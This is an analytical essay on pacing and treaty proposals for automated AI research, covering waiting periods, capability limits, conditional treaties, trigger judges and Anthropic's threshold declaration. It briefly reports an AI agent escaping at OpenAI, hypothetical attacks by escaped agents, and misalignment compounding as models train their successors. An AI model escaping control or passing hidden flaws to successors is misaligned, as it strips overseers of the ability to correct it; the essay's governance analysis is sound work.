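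annawang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that had completed its wait, so small gains would accumulate until the rule applied. If the rule compared each model with the one just before it, a developer could avoid waiting by improving in small steps. Ten steps of 5% compound to a gain of 63%, though no single step looks significant. An auditor could release a checkpoint early in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained a corrected version. Developers could keep training a checkpoint during its wait. If they had to stop, they might submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would build up and produce a larger jump later.

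Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research intended to make future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks. The 14-day commitment sensibly lets researchers use the new model for safety work immediately, but someone has to judge the purpose of any experiment that could advance both safety and capabilities.

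### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay attracted wide coverage, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the industry to keep building smarter AI, but with "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold (both principles quoted in Downes, 2026).

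Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed the same measure for industry-wide limits a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

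OpenAI's limit applies to a level of capability rather than to how fast developers reach it. A company could go from far below the limit to just below it in a week and still comply. Progress would slow only at the thresholds, while the developer gathered evidence about its safeguards. If this took three months each time, a developer could pass at most four thresholds a year, but how much its AI improved in that year would still depend on how far apart the thresholds were.

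This approach improves on a fixed wait because the delay would grow if safety research fell behind. But it also gives developers a strong reason to seek an easy test. Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more directly related to the danger than any score for predicting text. As Constantin notes, however, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That would be true in practice if the companies could decide among themselves when the limits should change, and the statement leaves that decision to "society" without naming an institution.

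### Domestic law, companies and states

The proposals are separate plans that address different parties. Amodei's November principles are for US law. He wants a federal act to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. IFP also focuses on preparations the United States can make alone, such as disclosure laws and a larger budget for CAISI.

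Developers would agree among themselves on both OpenAI's limits and the slowdown that Anthropic described in June. Companies want such an agreement because whoever acts cautiously first is at a disadvantage. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". But competition law may prevent an agreement, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Giving outside evaluators access raises no such problem, and a White House accord has since recommended similar access throughout the industry.

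Agreement between states is the least developed part of these proposals. The July signatories wanted an international effort but left others to decide what it would involve. IFP would use existing talks between the United States and China to draft joint guidelines and prepare to verify them. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. None of them has turned a waiting period or capability limit into terms that two governments could sign.

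Lifland and colleagues think it may be better to start with domestic rules anyway. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less that was worth stealing. This would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, but a Chinese developer that made its own discoveries could still catch up.

### Self-interest and regulatory capture

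Many critics distrust pacing because of who proposed it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before its June report. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf asks who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, compares a slower frontier to a moat around the companies already at it.

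Some of the proposed rules could well favor established companies. A large company can afford auditors and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can, and a limit on everyone's progress helps whoever is ahead stay ahead. Amodei's September essay presents this partly as a benefit, because coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead.

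The waiting period is different because it burdens the leader most. As Anthropic's own commitment is worded, a company catching up with existing models does not advance the frontier and would not have to wait. Amodei also supports stricter state laws and full liability, which would be odd if he were seeking protection from regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but objects to his broader strategy of leading the industry to raise its safety standards. Mowshowitz argues that this strategy draws competitors into a race to superintelligence as well, and that Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

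None of this fully answers Karpf. Under the voluntary commitment, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as capability research. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions, but only a law would let someone else overrule them.

### Doubts that AI will speed up AI

Pacing would be unnecessary if automation did not accelerate progress. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE in June doubted that AI could easily expand its own capabilities while computing power for training was so scarce, though he still favoured some regulation. IFP found good evidence that AI was doing a growing share of AI research. The length of software tasks that models could complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every seven months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a simple forecast that AI would perform more than 99% of AI research tasks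 by 2032.

Evidence that this speeds up AI progress overall was weaker. In August, Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no acceleration. IFP warned that even full automation might only keep progress at its usual pace, for instance if developers ran short of data or if gains in mathematics and programming did not carry over to work that is harder to check.

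IFP addresses the disagreement by making the response conditional. Someone who expects no acceleration can accept a threshold they think developers will never reach, while someone who expects an explosion gets a plan for dealing with it. This works better for a trigger based on speed than for a waiting period, which would delay the first significantly better model whether or not progress was accelerating.

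### How much time a wait would buy

Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read the September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but decided after the November essay that 85 was more accurate. He thinks only stopping the car would be safe. He assumes, optimistically, that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away. Even if Anthropic did no research during its 14-day waits, they would add only 84 days over those six generations.

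The delay for each generation would be shorter than the wait, because research continues with the previous model. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days sets research back by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days of work at the new speed.

| Research speed with the new model, relative to the old one | Time lost in a 60-day wait | Time lost in a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
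| 1.1 times | 5 days | 1 day |
| 2 times | 30 days | 7 days |
| 4 times | 45 days | 10.5 days |

Delaying a model has little effect if it is only slightly better than the last one, but a much larger effect if models improve in large jumps. The losses also accumulate, because each delayed model starts helping to build its successor later.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the combined effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the research group Lifland belongs to. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A straight line through the two results suggests that even a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months.

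Lifland reports similar results for earlier milestones. If a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would add a delay of only two or three days, because its other research would continue. Lifland says these estimates are highly uncertain. They also don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's estimates, since both sets were made with forecasting tools from the same group.

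Amodei presents the 14-day wait only as a small first step, and his proposed agency could extend the legal wait substantially. Lifland welcomes the experiment as practice but wants longer waits. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that would allow only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to do or assist AI research. Lifland also prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would restrict experiments regardless of which model designed them.

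The larger disagreement is about whether slowing down is enough. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

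Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. He thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so domestic pacing could not provide enough time without an agreement.

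## Agreements that take effect later, and who declares the line crossed

Governments that refuse to slow AI development now may still sign a conditional treaty, whose main obligation takes effect only after a defined event. They may also find it easier to agree on a halt while none of them knows which country will be ahead when the halt starts.

When the event that triggers the treaty is near, the signatories will know which country is leading. That country will have the most to lose from stopping, and any government that signed because it expected the event never to happen will have promised more than it meant to. These governments could avoid their obligations without openly breaking the treaty by denying that the event had occurred. A conditional treaty therefore needs a judge whose decision on whether it has occurred the signatories will accept.

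### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory has published two versions of its proposed treaty. The first, which appeared in TIME in 2024, has AI safety institutes decide when AI is "too close to loss of control" and the halt must begin. The Observatory chose these government bodies because they know how to test models and do not belong to the AI companies.

The halt would still allow developers to build AI for single tasks such as climate modelling. They could also build more general models if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% (one in 50,000) a year, the level that the Observatory says society accepts for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate such a figure for a reactor because they know how its parts fail, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI. The risks also add up, so if 20 models each ran at the limit for 20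 years, the total risk would be about 0.8%.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes the treaty as a pause that starts when the institutes find AI's risks unacceptable. The two versions differ in what they would stop.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
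|---|---|---|
| Activating event | AI comes too close to loss of control | The institutes determine that a model poses unacceptable risk |
| Dangers that count | Loss of control | Loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use |
| What stops | All potentially unsafe training in the signatory states | Development of the model in question |
| Duties before the event | States check each other's compliance | Audits of large models and their developers, reports from cloud companies, oversight of the chip supply chain |

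The 2025 version is more practical because the institutes would gain experience before having to make a difficult decision. They would set a threshold for training compute and revise it as algorithms improved. Public evaluators would test each model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. They could also demand a safety case showing that the risk stayed below a stated number.

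However, pausing one model is a weak response to automated research. A developer could pause the model that alarmed the institute and have its other models design a different one. The 2024 version would also stop the new project if the institutes considered it potentially unsafe.

The 2025 text is also ambiguous about the burden of proof. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But it requires states to pause a model only if the institutes "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. The difference matters when the evidence is inconclusive, and Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A strict institute could therefore trigger a pause for almost every large model under the first standard, while a lenient one might never trigger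 any under the second.

Neither version makes automated research a trigger by itself. Scholefield and colleagues mention AI development, along with deception and hacking, among the dangerous capabilities that evaluators may test for. One institute could decide that a model able to run AI research was an unacceptable risk, while another could disagree about the same model.

### A pause to hold a convention

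The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a much shorter halt in "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion", which Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates to January 2026. Forethought is an organisation that studies how the world might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI.

In MacAskill's plan, a panel of leading experts would decide whether the intelligence explosion had begun. AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators would guide the panel but not bind it. If the panel decided that it had begun, the United States would pause frontier development for one month, as it had promised, and host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models. The delegates would draft treaties on AI and on other issues the explosion would soon raise, such as new weapons and the ownership of resources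 in space, though the United States would probably make the final decisions.

MacAskill wants the panel to act before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country is so far ahead that the others have lost their bargaining power, but not until politicians can see that an explosion may be near and AI is good enough to help the delegates. If AI improves quickly, there may be very little time when all these conditions hold. MacAskill thinks the explosion will probably take months or a few years. He concedes that if it took only weeks, the convention would come too late unless countries had already agreed to pause as soon as the panel gave its verdict.

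The plan's main attraction is that it would give a gradual process a starting date. If AI takes over research bit by bit, there may be no clear moment when the explosion begins. An announcement by the panel would give governments something to respond to.

The short pause also makes the panel's job easier, because a mistaken call would stop the industry for only a month. Experts who could stop it indefinitely would want near-certainty and might wait too long. The United States would lose little as long as its lead is longer than a month, although its rivals would get an extra month to steal its models. But a month is very little time to negotiate several treaties. MacAskill hopes that a planned convention would prompt people to do much of the work beforehand. He would also allow the delegates to extend the pause.

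### Who could judge

Each of the main candidates for judge already has a part in some proposal.

| Judge | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic's safety policy | Sees all the evidence | Bears the cost of a halt |
| A national institute | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Can get access to companies in its own country | Answers to one of the rivals |
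| An expert panel | MacAskill's convention | Need not represent a government | Depends on others for evidence |
| An international body | MIRI's draft treaties | Can include both sides | May be slow or deadlocked |
| Each state for itself | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Requires no agreement | States may reach opposite conclusions |

Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most revealing tests only on models from their own country, because such tests require secret information and security clearance. Each institute would then have to accept the others' results. American and British evaluators have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic together, but their countries are close allies. The American institute also belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. In early 2025, China had no official institute, only five organisations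 that together did similar work.

An expert panel could include scientists from both countries, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety do, but its members would know only what companies and governments chose to show them. MacAskill does not say who would appoint the panel or what would happen if its members disagreed. Disagreement is likely because specialists already disagree about how to recognise an intelligence explosion.

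An international body could have its own inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect a site at short notice when one member suspects another of cheating. Scholefield and colleagues would leave states to enforce a pause, but they think international inspections of AI facilities would reduce suspicion between those states. MIRI's researchers would give an international body much more power, but Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the body's inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

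Such a body would need the United States and China as members, but they are moving apart. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

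Letting each state judge for itself whether the line has been crossed requires no new institution, but no state has to accept another's verdict. The threat of sabotage works this way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a milder version, in which a member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. That rule lets a state escape a duty, but it would work badly for activating one, because the states with the most to lose would never find that the triggering event had occurred.

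### Anthropic declares its own threshold met

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research in its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" that overall AI capabilities will improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, and twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

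Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these produce a 9-fold gain in one year and an 81-fold gain in two, so a company progressing at double the rate would make the 81-fold gain in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily be enough. An earlier version of the policy left this unclear, and Anthropic (2026) corrected it in April after readers pointed out the problem.

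Anthropic's judgement changed quickly. In February it admitted that ruling out an older version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for two new models described their effect on the speed of its research as "in line with current trends". Later that autumn, the company warned investors in its draft prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it amended the prospectus to announce that the company had met it, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research.

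A threshold based on expectations can trigger an agreement before research speeds up. If a company has to observe a doubling first, it needs months of data, and by then the faster research has already happened. But an expectation depends on forecasts and unpublished plans, and honest experts can disagree about the same plans.

The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Semafor reported that the company had abandoned an earlier pledge to stop training if AI crossed a threshold and it could not be certain of safety. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic may still choose to pause, but it plans instead to strengthen its security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Its candour in November is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave under a treaty, because if the declaration in its prospectus had required it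 to stop training, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties, rather than developers, have the final say on which safety arguments are adequate, and that countries align their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

### Could a rival accept the finding?

Suppose the United States and China had signed a treaty under which any developer's declaration halted frontier training in both countries, and China was six months behind. Anthropic's announcement would have stopped Chinese companies while they were behind, on the word of an American company. If a Chinese company had made the announcement instead, the US government would have suspected a trick to stop the American companies in the lead. Either government could reasonably have refused to comply.

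It could not easily check the claim either. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data but then removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That reason applies even more strongly to a foreign government with its own AI companies.

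Anthropic made its declaration in a prospectus, but that doesn't settle the matter either. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic would not have made the statement lightly. But fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to disclose every risk they can think of, and some investors may find rapidly accelerating research attractive. A sceptical official in Beijing could therefore read the statement as legal caution or as advertising.

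A rival could more easily accept a company's finding that it has crossed the line as a reason to start inspections than as a reason for a halt. The company has admitted something that invites scrutiny, and an inspection is far less disruptive. A company's claim that it has not crossed the line deserves less trust, because a company hiding its progress would say the same. A rival state would then have good reason to ask for proof.

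A treaty could therefore let any signatory's institute start a short joint halt, during which inspectors chosen by both sides would examine the evidence. A longer halt would need the inspectors' agreement. To discourage false alarms, the treaty could limit how often each state may start a halt. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar safeguard for emergency changes to its limits.

The inspectors would still need access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. Evaluators who worked there all year could confirm an alarm much faster than inspectors who arrived after it was raised. But either China would have to trust people chosen by an American company, or Anthropic would have to admit people China trusted.

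The two governments could also agree beforehand on a test that would persuade them both. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to start from the result that would convince policymakers and work backwards to the experiment. His example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. An equivalent for AI research might give a model a fixed number of chips and an older model to improve, with no human help. Each country could then run the test on its own models in front of the other's observers. But the test would measure only what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's declaration concerned the speed of a whole company.

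### How much AI improves while the judges deliberate

AI keeps improving during a dispute. One measure of its ability is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it with a given reliability. If time horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a procedure that takes *t* months.

| Length of procedure | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
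|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

Suppose someone raises the alarm when models can complete tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and the procedure that follows takes six months. By the end, models could do nearly three weeks' work if time horizons double every four months, or eight weeks' work if they double every two months. The pace may also change during the procedure. Three months at the slower rate followed by three at the faster one would multiply the time horizon by 4.8.

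Drafters can compensate by setting the trigger lower. If they want the halt to begin before models can do a 160-hour month of work, and the procedure takes six months, they would need to set the trigger at about 57 hours if the doubling time is four months, or 20 hours if it is two. They won't know the doubling time in advance. If they choose 20 hours to be safe and AI improves at the slower rate, the halt will begin six months earlier than necessary, and the companies will complain that the danger was exaggerated.

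The procedure also starts only when somebody notices that a model has crossed the line. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time between its regular evaluations from three months to six, partly because rushed testing gave poorer results. If a model crosses a line the day after a test, a six-month interval and a six-month procedure add up to a year, enough for eightfold growth at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, almost four months before the November declaration.

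More frequent meetings would save only a little time. The treaty Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023 requires states to review their compute cap at least once a year, while other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise such thresholds every couple of months. Halting training as soon as the alarm is raised would save much more time, because the judges would deliberate during the halt.

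### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The announcements that opened the US–China dialogue on AI in September 2026 did not mention automated research. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, without explaining how it would work. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement. The system could carry warnings about automated research if the two governments agreed to count it as an incident. As proposed, it seems better suited to events that have already happened, such as an attack by escaped AI agents, than to a company's forecast that its research is about to speed up. Sun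 Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests that the two sides agree on contact points and a classification of incidents, which would need to include automated research. Companies would probably have to take part too, since they would see the acceleration first, but Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out that the plan leaves out the private sector. The system would also depend on officials answering. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

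## How the definitions judge the same cases

Before two governments could count automated research as an incident, they would have to agree on which research qualifies. The proposals offer five definitions: the Beijing scientists' ban on self-improvement without human approval, ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs, MIRI's ban on restricted research, *Superintelligence Strategy*'s threshold of fully automated research, and a limit on the speed of progress. Most realistic examples would qualify under some of these definitions but not others.

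The table applies each definition to six cases. The developer builds frontier models and wants to make them more capable, and the small team in the last row works without AI. No pacing proposal gives a maximum speed, so the last column uses a figure from Anthropic's safety policy, which is twice the fastest pace that developers sustained before AI contributed much to research. "Forbidden" under MIRI's treaty means the work falls into a restricted category, although the agency could monitor it instead of banning it.

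| Case | No self-improvement without approval | No AI-driven AI research | No restricted research | No fully automated research | No progress above a set rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code while people choose the direction | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the code contains new training methods | Allowed | Depends on speed |
| One manager approves a fleet of agents, which then runs alone for months | Allowed, unless people must also assist | Forbidden | Forbidden if the agents seek better training methods | Forbidden, unless the approval counts as taking part | Depends on speed |
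| A model writes its successor's training data and grades its answers | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the method is new | Allowed | Depends on speed |
| A deployed system keeps updating its own weights | Forbidden unless people approved it | Depends on who chooses the lessons | Allowed within the training limits | Allowed | Allowed unless it improves very quickly |
| AI designs better AI chips | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed until the chips speed up progress |
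| A small team finds a large efficiency gain with little computing power | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if the gain is large enough |

### Writing code and training data

AI already writes most of the code at some developers, including more than 80% of what Anthropic added to its codebase by May 2026. ControlAI's rule forbids AI from helping "considerably" with the next model, and writing 80% of the code would very likely count. The approval rule and the line at full automation allow it, because people still decide what to try. MIRI's treaty applies the same restrictions whether a person or an AI writes the code. It allows an AI to write software that serves an existing model to customers, but prohibits even an engineer from writing a new training algorithm by hand.

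The speed limit is harder to apply. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, which is right at the threshold. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, judges that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Someone who preferred the lower figures could have used the same assessment to conclude that it had not.

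According to a summary by Globaia, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. A speed limit might therefore have stopped Anthropic in autumn 2026, but a ban on fully automated research would not have affected it.

When a model writes training data and grades its successor's answers, people still set the goals and start the training run, so the approval rule and the line at full automation allow this too. ControlAI's rule forbids it because one found system is improving another. MIRI's treaty treats repeating a known procedure as training, which it limits by computing power, and inventing a better procedure as restricted research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists reviewing training data for prohibited improvements as a possible check, so inspectors might have to judge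 the data as well as the code.

This case may be more dangerous than the coding one, even though the definitions judge them similarly, because a model that grades answers helps determine how its successor behaves. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. A person who approves the training run may not notice such a flaw among millions of grades.

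### A fleet with one signature

The approved fleet is the case most supporters of the proposals would want to stop. Anthropic's April experiment was a small version of it, using about $18,000 of computing power. A company could give thousands of agents a much larger budget and let them run unattended for months.

The manager's signature makes the project legal under the looser reading of the Beijing line. The project is also legal under the strict reading if choosing the goal counts as assistance. The line at full automation has a similar weakness. The research looks fully automated because the agents choose every experiment, but the company could argue that it isn't because the manager set its direction.

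ControlAI's rule clearly forbids the project because the agents are improving AI, whether or not anyone approved the work. MIRI's treaty also forbids it if the agents are looking for better training methods. The speed limit can't be applied until someone measures the results, which after months of unsupervised work could arrive all at once in a model far better than the last.

### Weights, chips and small discoveries

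A deployed system that keeps updating its weights comes closest to the literal meaning of self-improvement. The approval rule requires somebody to agree to the updates, but drafters would have to decide whether one approval covers every later update. ControlAI's definition would cover the system if it invents exercises for itself and learns from them, because AI is then improving AI. It would not cover hand-written code that adjusts the weights using customers' ratings, because people designed that process. MIRI's treaty would treat the updates as further training and limit their computing power. A ban on fully automated research would not apply, since learning from use is not research. A speed limit would apply if the system improved quickly enough, but a regulator who tested it only at release would miss the change.

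AI can also improve AI through hardware, as Field and colleagues point out. Faster chips let a developer run more AI researchers and more experiments. However, the Beijing line concerns AI systems, ControlAI leaves out chip design, and designing chips is not AI research in the usual sense. A speed limit would take effect only after a factory had made the chips and a developer had installed them. MIRI's book treaty restricts chip design from the start. Scher describes chip research as only "potentially" restricted under the agreement that MIRI's researchers published separately, so MIRI's two texts may differ on this case.

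Unlike the approved fleet, a small team's efficiency gain involves no AI, and only the result matters. Scher cites an investigation which found that developers had discovered about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's treaty lets anyone own 16 such chips without monitoring. The team would still need more chips to find out whether its discovery held in large models.

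If a human discovery sped up AI progress, a plain speed limit would count the gain, but a threshold like Anthropic's would not, because it also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the acceleration. That condition makes sense if the worry is AI escaping human control, but less so if the worry is that society has too little time to prepare, since a human discovery can shorten that time just as much as automation can.

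### How much speed a few human decisions cost

Any rule that depends on human involvement has to specify how much involvement is enough. If AI does a share *f* of a project's work *s* times as fast as people, Amdahl's law says the project runs at 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times its original speed. The table assumes *s* = 100, and its last column shows the share of the sped-up project's time spent on human work.

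| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed | Share of project time spent on human work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 times | 96% |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 99% | 50 times | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99 times | 1% |
| 100% | 100 times | 0% |

A company that left people 1% of the work would not have fully automated its research, but it would still work 50 times as fast as before. Its rivals would have good reason to be alarmed, yet they would have no grounds to act under a threshold of full automation.

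The last 1% still matters because removing it doubles the speed. If AI worked 1,000 times as fast as people, removing it would take the company from 91 times its old speed to 1,000 times. The word "fully" therefore makes a real difference when people do necessary work that AI cannot speed up, and competition gives companies a strong incentive to automate fully.

Suppose instead that the fleet's manager is only nominally involved, signing a form once a month without reading the results. The signing amounts to one ten-thousandth of the original work. The fleet already runs at 99 times the old speed, so removing the manager would hardly make it faster. Drafters could treat research as fully automated if removing people would barely speed it up. Inspectors could estimate the speedup from records of how long experiments wait for human decisions.

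The test would not settle every dispute, because time is evidence that people are involved in the research but doesn't measure how much they control it. A research director might need only an hour to choose the right project, and that choice could matter more than everything else people did that year. A company could also delay its research without anyone checking it, for example by leaving results in a manager's inbox for a week.

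### Why research may not follow the formula

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can change how they work. If AI takes over the coding, people can spend more time choosing experiments. Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if its models never developed good research judgement, because each person could direct far more work.

The law also describes a single speed-up, whereas recursive self-improvement can raise both *f* and *s* repeatedly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this process. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. In this model, people always do some of the work, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough.

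On Tadepalli's baseline figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If people start with 10% of the work, three doublings leave them with about 0.65%. Amdahl's law would then cap the overall speed-up at about 150 times, up from ten times at the start. A trigger set at full automation would never fire during an explosion of this kind.

For an explosion to occur, AI has to become more capable and also need less compute to run, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks and support more automated researchers. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different estimates of progress in capability and efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49% of them, and efficiency progress was weaker than capability progress in 80%. The estimates are noisy and come from different periods, so the 49% figure is not a forecast.

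This model gives the small team's discovery more importance than most of the definitions do. In its baseline case, cutting the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved. MIRI's treaty restricts such research, while a ban on fully automated research would allow it as long as people take part. But existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so a regulator could not know whether a 6% cut was enough. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the tightest limit.

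### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Even if AI did all the work people now do, research would still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose experiments take up 30% of a project's time and AI cannot shorten them. If AI does everything else 100 times as fast, the whole project is only 3.3 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same result if engineering makes up about a third of the process.

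Researchers disagree about how tight this limit would be after full automation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback from automated research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to an explosion without additional hardware.

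Five researchers at leading AI companies took the objection seriously when interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies replacing each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply the company's intellectual labour by 900. The researchers still expected computing power to hold back progress, though they thought AI could probably learn much more from each experiment.

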